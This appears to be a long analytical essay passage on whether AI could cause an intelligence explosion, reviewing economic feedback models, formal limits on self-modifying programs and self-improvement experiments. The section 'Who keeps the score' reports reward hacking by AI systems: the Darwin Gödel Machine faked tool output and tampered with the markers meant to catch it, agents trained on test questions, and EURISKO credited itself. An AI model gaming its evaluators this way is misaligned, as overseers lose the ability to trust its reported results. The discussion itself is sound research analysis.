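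He finds it plausible that progress would begin as an exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI takes over the work and the generation time falls. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as the system approaches a ceiling, which could be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

This is a weaker criticism of the belief than it may seem. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, and Ord has made that kind of explosion look very unlikely. But the predictions of Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky did not depend on capabilities becoming infinite, and most people who expect an explosion would count Ord's second phase as one.

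The time it takes to train each generation counts against the strong version of the intelligence explosion claim. If training a new model takes three months, a year contains four generations, and a thousandfold gain in that year would require each to be more than five times as capable as the last. A takeoff within days would require rounds of improvement that take hours, and so far rounds that short have changed only the software around the model.

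Ord also warns that a measure of AI progress can become infinite even when the underlying improvement is finite. If an AI goes from making a mistake once an hour to once a week, then once a century, and finally never, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but the AI has only reached 100% accuracy on its tasks. He thinks METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that a model can complete reliably, is somewhat like this. It could rise towards infinity on a particular set of computer tasks without the model becoming as intelligent as a person.

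### Estimating the returns to research

Jones's equation contains a way to measure whether λ is greater than β. If *A* has been growing at a steady percentage rate, the growth of research effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty, so

λ ÷ β = growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of research effort

For example, if efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, the ratio is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6. A ratio above 1 means that *r* is above 1, so AI researchers could keep progress accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips.

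Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in March 2025, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected evidence on how quickly software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured research effort by the number of human researchers in each field. They found that the software had probably been improving faster than the effort was growing. In their model, the feedback would then overcome diminishing returns once AI does all the research.

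This is an advance on Bostrom, who had assumed falling recalcitrance on the basis of Moore's law. Its weak point is the measure of effort. While AI companies were hiring more researchers, they were also buying many more chips for experiments. If the chips account for part of the progress, then adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the ratio suggests.

### Whether research would run out of computing power

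The effect of adding researchers depends on how easily they can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, clever planning can largely make up for a shortage of experiments. When it is below 1, researchers and experiments are needed in a roughly fixed proportion, so extra researchers have to wait for computing time.

The next table shows how much faster research becomes when labour increases but computing power stays the same. It uses the standard formula, with equal weight on labour and computing power.

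| σ | 10 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 times faster |
| 1 | 3.2 times faster | 100 times faster |
| 2 | 4.3 times faster | 2,550 times faster |

The bottleneck objection is most precise in the top row, where even an unlimited number of AI researchers cannot more than double the speed of research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions for an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, λ still has to be greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. With equal shares, the earlier example of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 then gives an exponent of 0.9 instead of 1.2, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. If σ is below 1, AI labour cannot sustain the acceleration. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one easier, in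 which case human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

They tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' salaries. A company that can easily use one in place of the other should respond by buying far more computing power per employee. Across 27 observations, each of one company in one year, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing power per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that computing power would not be a bottleneck.

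They then assumed instead that researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best existing ones, which keep growing. Research then depends on how many such experiments a company can afford, and the price of each one has been rising faster than wages. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers without extra experiments add nothing.

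The most direct statistical test of the bottleneck so far gives opposite answers under the two assumptions, and the data do not show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would not affect the results, but one that changed over time would. It would distort the second estimate most, because a constant ratio implies that every company could always run the same number of large experiments.

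Both sides also have arguments that don't depend on this regression. AI researchers might design experiments more carefully, or learn from small ones. If results from a model a thousandth of the usual size carried over to the largest models, a company could run a thousand times as many experiments. But work by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that many improvements help only at large scale. In that work, training efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If this pattern holds, better algorithms would soon be of little help to a company that stopped buying chips, however many AI researchers it had. This seems to be the most serious technical problem for an explosion driven by software alone.

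Thorstad's point about processes that can only partly speed up applies here too. If AI can improve some steps in training but not others, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress feeds on itself for a while, then stalls until AI can work on the step holding it back. The investment firm Paradigm built a web game on these models, *RSI Simulator*, which illustrates the same behaviour, though its designers chose the numbers to teach players, not to make predictions.

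Acceleration could also be "narrow", with AI continuing to get better at optimising algorithms and solving mathematical problems but not at work that is harder to check. This would answer Chollet's doubts about feedback but leave much of Salvaggio's criticism unanswered.

### What one point of capability is worth

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* first appeared in July 2026, and its nine authors revised it in September. They tried to measure the loop as it is now, while humans still do part of the work. In their model, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

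1. The return to research, which is the ratio that Eth and Davidson estimated.
2. The increase in research effort that comes from a more capable AI.
3. The increase in capability that comes from more efficient algorithms.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments had all been roughly tripling every year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On past data, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. With a return of 1, keeping up the pace after efficiency has tripled takes three times as much research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a seven-point gain in capability triples research effort, or roughly 15% more effort per point.

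The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so seven points would increase research effort by a factor of about 1.9 rather than 3. Even this is probably too high, since the authors think the engineers overestimated their gains.

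On these numbers, the feedback loop exists but is too weak to sustain itself. The authors do not think this refutes an intelligence explosion. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, two of them reviewed the possible bottlenecks and wrote that they did not find the evidence for any bottleneck "overwhelming". They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

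### Naam's calculation

In September, Naam (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". However, he thinks that narrow superintelligence already exists and expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

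Naam's chart of the loop's strength is based on Cunningham and colleagues' model, so the disagreement is mainly about the inputs. In the published calculation, the loop has a little over half the required strength, while Naam estimates between a tenth and a fifth. The next table applies the same equation to different inputs, all within the range of evidence that Cunningham and colleagues discuss.

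| Assumptions | Strength of the loop (above 1, it sustains itself) |
|---|---|
| Engineers work 4 times as fast, and all of this counts as research effort | 0.56 |
| As above, but efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |
| As in the first row, but the whole gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.1 |
| Engineers work 4 times as fast, but labour is only a third of research | 0.19 |
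| Engineers work twice as fast, and labour is only a third of research | 0.09 |

The last two rows show that modest changes to the assumptions can produce a gap as large as Naam's. Faster engineers do not make experiments run faster, and one estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure. Counting labour as a third of research makes the loop five times too weak, and halving the speed-up as well makes it about eleven times too weak.

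Naam gives several reasons to expect low numbers. He argues that real research is much harder than benchmark tasks, and that impressive statistics about AI's contribution translate into much less actual progress. He also argues that companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up their present pace, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Consistent with this last point, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been rising that quickly without a similar jump in results, the return to research is lower than 1.

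But the second and third rows of the table are as defensible as the last two. Estimates of how fast efficiency grows range from threefold to tenfold a year, and the higher figure would put the loop above the threshold. The original fourfold gain would too, if most of it came with the latest models. The same equation can therefore give any answer from 0.09 to 1.2, depending on which published estimates are used. Naam can reasonably say that the best evidence does not show a self-sustaining loop, but his factor of five to ten is much less well supported.

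A larger difference between Naam and Forethought is the period they analyze. Naam says that even fully autonomous self-improvement would probably not run away, but his "best current data" come from a time when people still do much of the research. While AI does only part of the job, the people doing the rest limit how much a better AI can help. Once AI does the whole job, that limit disappears, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the entire workforce. Eth and Davidson's model begins at that point. A loop of 0.2 today is therefore compatible with a much stronger one after full automation, provided that computing power does not become the bottleneck. Naam's calculation is good evidence that an explosion has not started, but weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation.

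### Chips, rivals and delay

Davidson's more recent work suggests another answer to Naam. In April 2026, several months before Naam's essay, Davidson and three economists published a general model of feedback between different kinds of research and the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the software loop in such a model does not have to reach 1 by itself, because the loops that run through the economy add to it. A software loop of 0.56 would need another 0.44 from chips and data.

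This makes the computing bottleneck less permanent, since a company can buy more computing power when it runs short. It also makes the explosion slower, because factories and power stations have to be built first. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. The economic loops could support the middle version of the belief, but they offer almost no support for a takeoff within days.

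Naam's observation that progress shows no sign of running away is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for the feedback loop, which compares the extra research productivity from an improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The threshold is 1, as with Yudkowsky's *k*.

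In Burtsev's simplest model, the reproduction number does not depend on how fast progress already is. A company with a huge budget can advance rapidly while the number is below 1, and a loop above 1 may at first be too slow for anyone to notice. With a reproduction number of 1.05 and a year between generations, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 5% a year. At 1.5 the limit is 50% a year, and adding staff and chips cannot raise it unless the time between generations falls. The shape of a benchmark curve is therefore poor evidence of whether the number is above or below 1. This applies to believers too, including those who cite METR's estimate, reported by Salvaggio, that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace last year, mostly because of AI assistance.

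Burtsev also shows why measuring one company at a time may be a mistake. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from what the other discovers. Neither has a self-sustaining loop alone, but their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Hanson argued in 2008 that leaks would stop any one project from pulling far ahead. In Burtsev's model, the same leaks make it easier for the whole industry to accelerate. Burtsev does not forecast this acceleration, and in his model it ends when the remaining improvements within the current approach to AI become too hard to find.

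The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, called himself agnostic and said that Naam's case rested on many assumptions. By November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he had begun to doubt that people worried about AI safety should be arguing about an explosion at all. He had already written that AI in 2040 would look godlike with or without one. But whether an explosion happens still affects how much time people would have to respond, and AI companies could do a lot to narrow the range of estimates.

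The strength of the feedback loop depends directly on the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems as researchers, but nobody outside the companies knows that share. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would test the bottleneck properly but cost a great deal. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

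## Formal limits on, and experiments with, programs that rewrite themselves

The economists' models assume that software can improve software and estimate how fast. Some critics dispute that assumption. They think transhumanists misunderstand self-modification, either because no mind can understand itself well enough to improve itself, or because theorems in logic and computer science stand in the way. These claims are easier to test than most in this dispute, since researchers have been building programs that rewrite parts of themselves for more than forty years.

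### The black box objection

One objection to self-improving AI is that any mind clever enough to be worth improving is too complicated to understand itself, and would become more complicated as it became cleverer. People can't inspect their own neurons and wouldn't know what to change if they could, and the objection holds that an AI would be in the same position. Yampolskiy, whose 2015 paper collects arguments against self-improving software, calls this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He points out that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. He also gives a version about memory, in which a system that models itself completely needs all of its memory for the model and has no room for the results. Any memory it adds becomes part of the system it has to model.

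But improvement seldom requires complete understanding. Programmers speed up one part of a large program without knowing how the rest works, and a program could do the same to itself, for example by enlarging its store of facts while leaving its reasoning alone. If it can't predict what a change will do, it can make the change in a copy, test the copy, and delete it if it does worse. It can also build a successor with a new design, as Good's machine does, which requires knowledge of AI design rather than of its own workings. The best evidence comes from the history of AI, since engineers have made each generation of large language models better than the last while understanding little of what goes on inside them.

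One popular reply has weakened. Believers could once imagine an AI made of tidy modules, with source code and documentation, that would understand itself far better than people understand their brains. But today's models consist mostly of billions of numbers that neither people nor the models themselves can read like a program.

The argument from memory fails because a program can obtain and use a complete description of its own code. This follows from Kleene's second recursion theorem, which Zhang and colleagues build on in their paper on introspection. The simplest examples are quines, short programs that print their own source code. A quine has an active part and a coded description of that part. It uses the description twice, first to write out the active part and then to write out the description itself, which avoids an infinite regress.

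They still defend a modest form of the objection. They hypothesise that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own operation and the changes it is considering, and they find no evidence that current language models can do this fully. They note that when a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, the answers stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they sometimes get worse. This is a real weakness, but it is in judging work, which may not require a system to simulate itself, just as a novelist can judge a draft well without knowing any neuroscience.

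### A machine that waits for proof

A cautious designer might want a guarantee that every change is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, showed what such a guarantee would involve. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, named his design after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with two programs, an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, and works as follows:

1. The designer gives the machine a goal, such as the highest expected total of rewards over the rest of its life.
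2. The designer also supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the goal, and whatever anyone knows about the environment.
3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the software, together with attempted proofs about them.
4. When it finds a proof that making a particular rewrite now would bring higher expected reward than leaving the software as it is, the machine makes the rewrite.

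The rewrite can replace anything, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber also proved that each rewrite is, in one sense, the best available given the axioms and the machine's resources, rather than just the first small gain found. The machine must prove that switching now is better than keeping its current software and continuing to search, since it might find a better rewrite later.

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, it also has to ignore those whose proofs it can't find in time. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this, and wrote that without a proof of a rewrite's usefulness, "humans cannot do much either".

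It seems clear that improving a program doesn't require proof that a change will help. Engineers routinely adopt changes because tests show that they work, and nobody proved that the transformer would outperform earlier designs before using it. Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help, and such proofs are so hard to find for programs that interact with the outside world that it would probably search indefinitely.

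Schmidhuber's design refutes the strongest form of the criticism by showing that a program can, without contradiction, be able to rewrite all of itself and make only changes that are improvements. The design is not evidence of an intelligence explosion, because it does not determine how many provable improvements exist or how long the machine needs to find each one.

### Trusting a successor

Yudkowsky ran into a related difficulty when he tried to work out how a self-improving AI could keep its goals. In the 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he announced a draft paper written with his colleague Marcello Herreshoff. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build another agent with the same goals, which is willing to build another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor.

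Suppose that a machine acts only on what it can prove in some formal system, T, which includes arithmetic. It wants to build a faster successor that also reasons in T. The successor is useful because it will find proofs that its maker hasn't thought of, so the maker can't check them all beforehand. It needs a general guarantee that, for every statement P,

if T proves P, then P is true.

If P is "1 = 2", the guarantee means that T never proves 1 = 2, and so that T is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem (1955) extends this to every statement: T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. The machine therefore can't approve a successor that is as strong a reasoner as itself, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013)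 notes that, for the same reason, the machine can't verify its own reasoning even before the modification.

A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so a machine could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Every generation would then have to be logically weaker than the one before, so a machine that starts ten levels above the weakest useful system could approve only ten generations in a row.

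The theorem applies to machines that require proof, and require it to cover everything a successor might prove. A machine can still check a successor's proofs one at a time, or test the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the successor think but not act, which reduces the problem to one its author knows how to solve. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief are subject to the obstacle, and constructs two that avoid it.

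The obstacle also disappears for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong. They sketch proofs that certain agents of this type would have no reason to modify themselves if an agent's success depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks. They call their first results unsatisfying, partly because the results depend too heavily on the assumptions.

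None of this makes an intelligence explosion less likely. AI companies build successors to their models without proving anything about them, and a careless AI could do the same. Yudkowsky's concern was safety. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of corrupting an AI's goals, the goals would have only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. A proof from true axioms adds no new risk at each step, and he thought some changes, such as those to the code that interprets the goals, might need such certainty. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a follow-up paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also presents the problem as part of keeping an explosion "aligned with human interests".

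Yudkowsky admitted that the work was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared it to describing how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power. That is a long way from building a chess computer, he said, but anyone who can't do even that is confused about chess. A commenter replied that so many models of future AI were equally plausible that this one was very unlikely to be relevant. The commenter has been right so far, because recent self-improving systems choose their changes by testing.

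### Yampolskiy's list

Yampolskiy wrote that recursively self-improving software had not been proven even to be possible, and he collected every objection he could find. Several are based on real mathematical or physical limits, but those limits rule out less than they seem to.

| Limit | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits on computing speed, energy and matter | Endless growth in computing power | Growth far beyond any present computer |
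| Problems that no program can solve exactly in a reasonable time | A machine that solves everything perfectly | Approximate solutions, which are all that people have either |
| Rice's theorem | A test that can tell whether any program whatever is intelligent | Tests of particular programs on particular tasks |
| The procrastination paradox | Progress by a machine that always finds a change as good tomorrow as today | Progress by a machine that loses something by waiting |
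| Mahoney's bound | An isolated program that creates much new information | Programs that take in data or gain skill from long computation |

Matthew Mahoney considered a program that writes a better program, which writes a better one, and so on, with no outside input. He measured each program by its algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest description that would reproduce it. Running the sequence from the first program reproduces the *n*th, so a description needs only the first program and the number *n*. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so the millionth program contains only about 20 bits more than the first. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

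But the shortest description of a program is a poor measure of what it can do. AlphaGo Zero's could also be short, because it consists of the rules of Go, a learning procedure, and a running time. By this measure the program learned almost nothing in three days, yet it went from random moves to superhuman play. An AI that can read, run experiments or talk to people is not isolated, so Mahoney's bound doesn't apply to it.

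Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, modifies itself, and then solves it. Because the program made the modification, that step counts as part of solving the problem, so the program could solve it all along, which is a contradiction. The same argument would prove that nobody can learn a new language. The mistake is to treat what a system could do eventually as something it can do now. An intelligence explosion is a claim about how quickly a system gets from one to the other.

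Yampolskiy's more practical worries are harder to dismiss. Bugs that do no immediate harm are difficult to detect, so they may build up over generations until the software fails or starts evaluating its successors incorrectly. It is also often unclear what counts as an improvement. One version might be better at chess and another at poker, and nobody has a good test for intelligence well above the human level. Both problems get worse as the system becomes more capable and people check less of its work. Yampolskiy also reports an economic objection from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who thought an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to improve itself, because it couldn't compete with a specialist such as Intel.

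Although Yampolskiy had compiled the most thorough list of formal objections up to that time, his conclusions are closer to the believers' views than to the critics'. He concludes that present systems are probably very far below the limits he describes, and that self-improvement that eventually stopped could still produce something that looked like superintelligence to people today.

### What the programs did

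The experiments are more informative than the theorems. The earliest famous one is EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford around 1980. It contained a large set of heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas, and could apply them to one another to produce new ones. Lenat used it to design a fleet for a complicated space-war game called Traveller. The fleet won a national tournament in 1981, and a second fleet won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat regularly reviewed the program's results and steered it, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win.

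One EURISKO heuristic earned almost the highest possible rating by listing itself as a contributor to other heuristics' discoveries. Lenat had to prevent the program from modifying part of itself. After the early successes, new heuristics produced smaller and smaller gains, and he moved on to Cyc because he believed programs first needed a great deal of common knowledge.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to rewrite other programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, has the language model change some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user normally supplies. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct programs with high scores go back into the population, and that the system preserves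 some variety so that it doesn't settle too early on one approach.

People also have to write the instructions and a first, usually naive, solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid answers. The experts often didn't know exactly what they wanted until they saw what the system did with their first attempts.

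AlphaEvolve has improved the systems it depends on, though it does not rewrite itself. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that it made an important piece of the code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power through better scheduling. Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so this is a complete feedback loop, but a weak one. Google would need about a hundred more savings of 0.7% to double its effective computing power.

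In Karpathy's "autoresearch", from March 2026, an AI agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. In about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. The improvements also worked on a model twice as deep, according to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a practitioner's overview of the field. Karpathy had not found these improvements by hand, though most were small adjustments to settings, and one type only changed the random seed. He chose the goal, the measure and the time limit, and the agent never altered the model it ran on.

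*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a program that comes closer to the original idea of a seed AI. It pursues Schmidhuber's aim using tests instead of proofs. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that directs it. The agent writes modified versions of that software, and the system tests each version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions as starting points for further changes. Because modifying the agent is a programming task, an agent that gets better at the tests should also get better at modifying itself. The system's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

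Its designers did not let it change the underlying language model, the tests, or the step that decides what the agent should try to improve next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the last of these restrictions in *Hyperagents*. They point out that the earlier design works only where doing the task and improving the agent need the same skill. An agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. In their system, one program contains both the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements, and it can edit both.

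The researchers tested the system on programming, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots, and grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. In programming it did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed it specifically for programming. It also developed general tools for improvement, such as a lasting memory and a way to track its performance. To test whether these tools carried over to a new field, the researchers took agents that had improved on paper reviews and robotics and used them to produce agents for grading mathematics. The transferred agents remained good at producing other agents, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes improvements.

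The *Hyperagents* results are the best evidence so far that a program can get better at improving itself, an ability Yampolskiy could still describe as purely theoretical in 2015. They also go beyond most work in the field. In a 2026 survey, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues warn that a system may keep producing better agents without becoming any better at improving them. But *Hyperagents* did not find an intelligence explosion. The language model was still frozen, people still chose the tasks and tests, and the researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

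### Picking apples

Cunningham and Shetty, both of METR, have a simple explanation of why an agent can make quick progress and then stop. Possible improvements to a program are like apples on a tree. A robot picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the high ones. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

apples left = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

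Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and on AI agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term counts low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts high apples, which only humans can pick.

The table uses made-up values. The agent can reach 40% of the apples, and it finds them ten times as fast as a human for the same money (r_A = 1, r_H = 0.1).

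| Total spending | Apples left, humans only | Apples left, agent only | Apples left, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 82% | 65% | 65% |
| 5 | 61% | 60% | 48% |
| 10 | 37% | 60% | 29% |
| 20 | 14% | 60% | 11% |

The agent is well ahead at first, but the humans overtake it soon after spending reaches 5. The best plan is to spend about 1.8 on the agent and everything after that on humans. Running the agent a second time adds almost nothing, because it has already made most of the improvements it can. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could add between a week and a month of professional work to a program that experts had already optimised, and that running them twice would not add twice as much.

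Results from a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's standard as quickly as possible are consistent with this. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new training method devised by humans, cut the time by 21%, and makers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two improvements from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, using techniques that any experienced programmer would recognise.

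In this model, progress jumps once with each new generation of AI, then returns to the human pace. The models in the previous section predict lasting acceleration instead, because they represent the state of knowledge as a single number and so treat easy and hard improvements alike.

The model doesn't rule out an explosion, though. Cunningham and Shetty also consider a robot that grows taller by eating the apples it picks. Its growth sustains itself if the density of apples at the height it has reached, multiplied by the growth from each apple, is more than 1. Suppose the robot grows by 10 centimetres, and the apples this brings within reach let it grow by another 8, then 6.4, and so on. It will gain 50 centimetres in all and stop. If the first 10 centimetres instead lead to another 12.5, it will grow faster and faster until it reaches a sparser part of the tree. Nobody knows how dense the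 improvements to AI are at the heights that matter. Cunningham and Shetty present this part of the model only as a proof of concept.

In all of the recent experiments, the language model doing the work stayed the same throughout. Progress would therefore level off whether or not an intelligence explosion was possible, which limits what the levelling off can prove. A real test would compare successive generations of models to see whether each one, without human help, improves the next by more than its predecessor improved it.

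AI models have become more capable since March. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had solved the easiest of Paul Erdős's open problems, and that the next big advance in the models might solve a few more. GPT-6 has since solved Millennium Prize problems, which are far harder. But humans did much of the work of making GPT-6, so this progress is not evidence that AI can improve itself without human help.

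### Who keeps the score

Every recent system described here depends on an automatic score. This fits Salvaggio's objection that self-improvement needs an automatic signal in place of human judgement. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise says that a self-improving loop "is exactly as trustworthy as its judge".

In the Meta-Agent Challenge, AI systems had a day to build a working agent from scratch, and only 5 of 39 configurations beat a simple agent made by a human engineer. One system built a program that deliberately failed so that its error messages would reveal the correct answers. In PostTrainBench, agents had to carry out the final stage of a language model's training. The best run averaged 23% of the human baseline. Some agents trained on the test questions, and others downloaded a model that someone else had already finished training. But the agents beat human experts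 on the one part of the benchmark with a clear score that was hard to cheat.

The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes faked the output of its tools and tampered with the markers its designers used to detect the faking. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic was an early case of this problem. A program that selects whatever scores well will also select ways of scoring well without doing the work. According to the overview, stronger models do this more often and more subtly.

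In his November 2026 reply to Cindy Wu, Patel answers that AI research has plenty of good scores. In his view, success at predicting unseen text directly measures progress in the first stage of training, because that stage consists of learning to predict text. He also proposes tests that don't depend on any particular design, such as how quickly an AI trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. His examples of narrow methods that spread are the transformer and the reasoning model. Developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models now help in many other fields. Patel expects that a model around the level of GPT-7 or GPT-8 could produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

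This is a good reply to the claim that AI research can't be scored. Karpathy's experiment used almost exactly the measure that Patel recommends, and the gains were real. It is a less successful reply to Wu's complaint that people must protect a measure from gaming as well as choose it. An agent can get an excellent score for predicting unseen text by finding the text and training on it, as some agents did in PostTrainBench. The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine dealt with this by having humans do the final checks. If AI companies did the same, the loop might still run quickly, but it would not be fully autonomous.

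A good measure can also take a long time to produce a result. Karpathy's agent found out within five minutes whether an idea worked. Cunningham and Shetty think the first stage of training large models will be one of the hardest areas for agents, because learning whether a change helps at full scale takes so long and costs so much. Patel's measure exists even for ideas that help only in the largest models, but an automated researcher might have to wait months for the result.

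## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

The language model stayed the same throughout those experiments. AI companies switch to a new model every few months, and their staff use each model to help build the next, so any acceleration should appear there first. As late as December 2025, critics could claim that no empirical support for an intelligence explosion had emerged in the sixty years since Good's paper. The best-known experiment at the time even suggested that AI made programmers slower.

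### METR's trial with programmers

METR ran the experiment between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they already worked on, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the Claude models of the time.

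The developers took about 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Because METR assigned the tasks at random, the slowdown can't be explained by developers saving their hardest tasks for the AI. But the sample was small, and the developers knew their projects so well that an assistant could help them relatively little. The trial also tested ordinary programming rather than AI research. The speed result applies to the tools of early 2025, but the finding about how well developers judge AI's effect on their work is still more relevant, because much of the later evidence consists of programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

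Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the results. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

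The most rigorous method therefore stopped working just as the tools were improving, and METR turned to surveys. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people also use AI for tasks that were hardly worth doing before. Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. These answers suggest a rising trend, but the 2025 trial found that self-reports of this kind were wrong even about whether AI sped people up or slowed them down.

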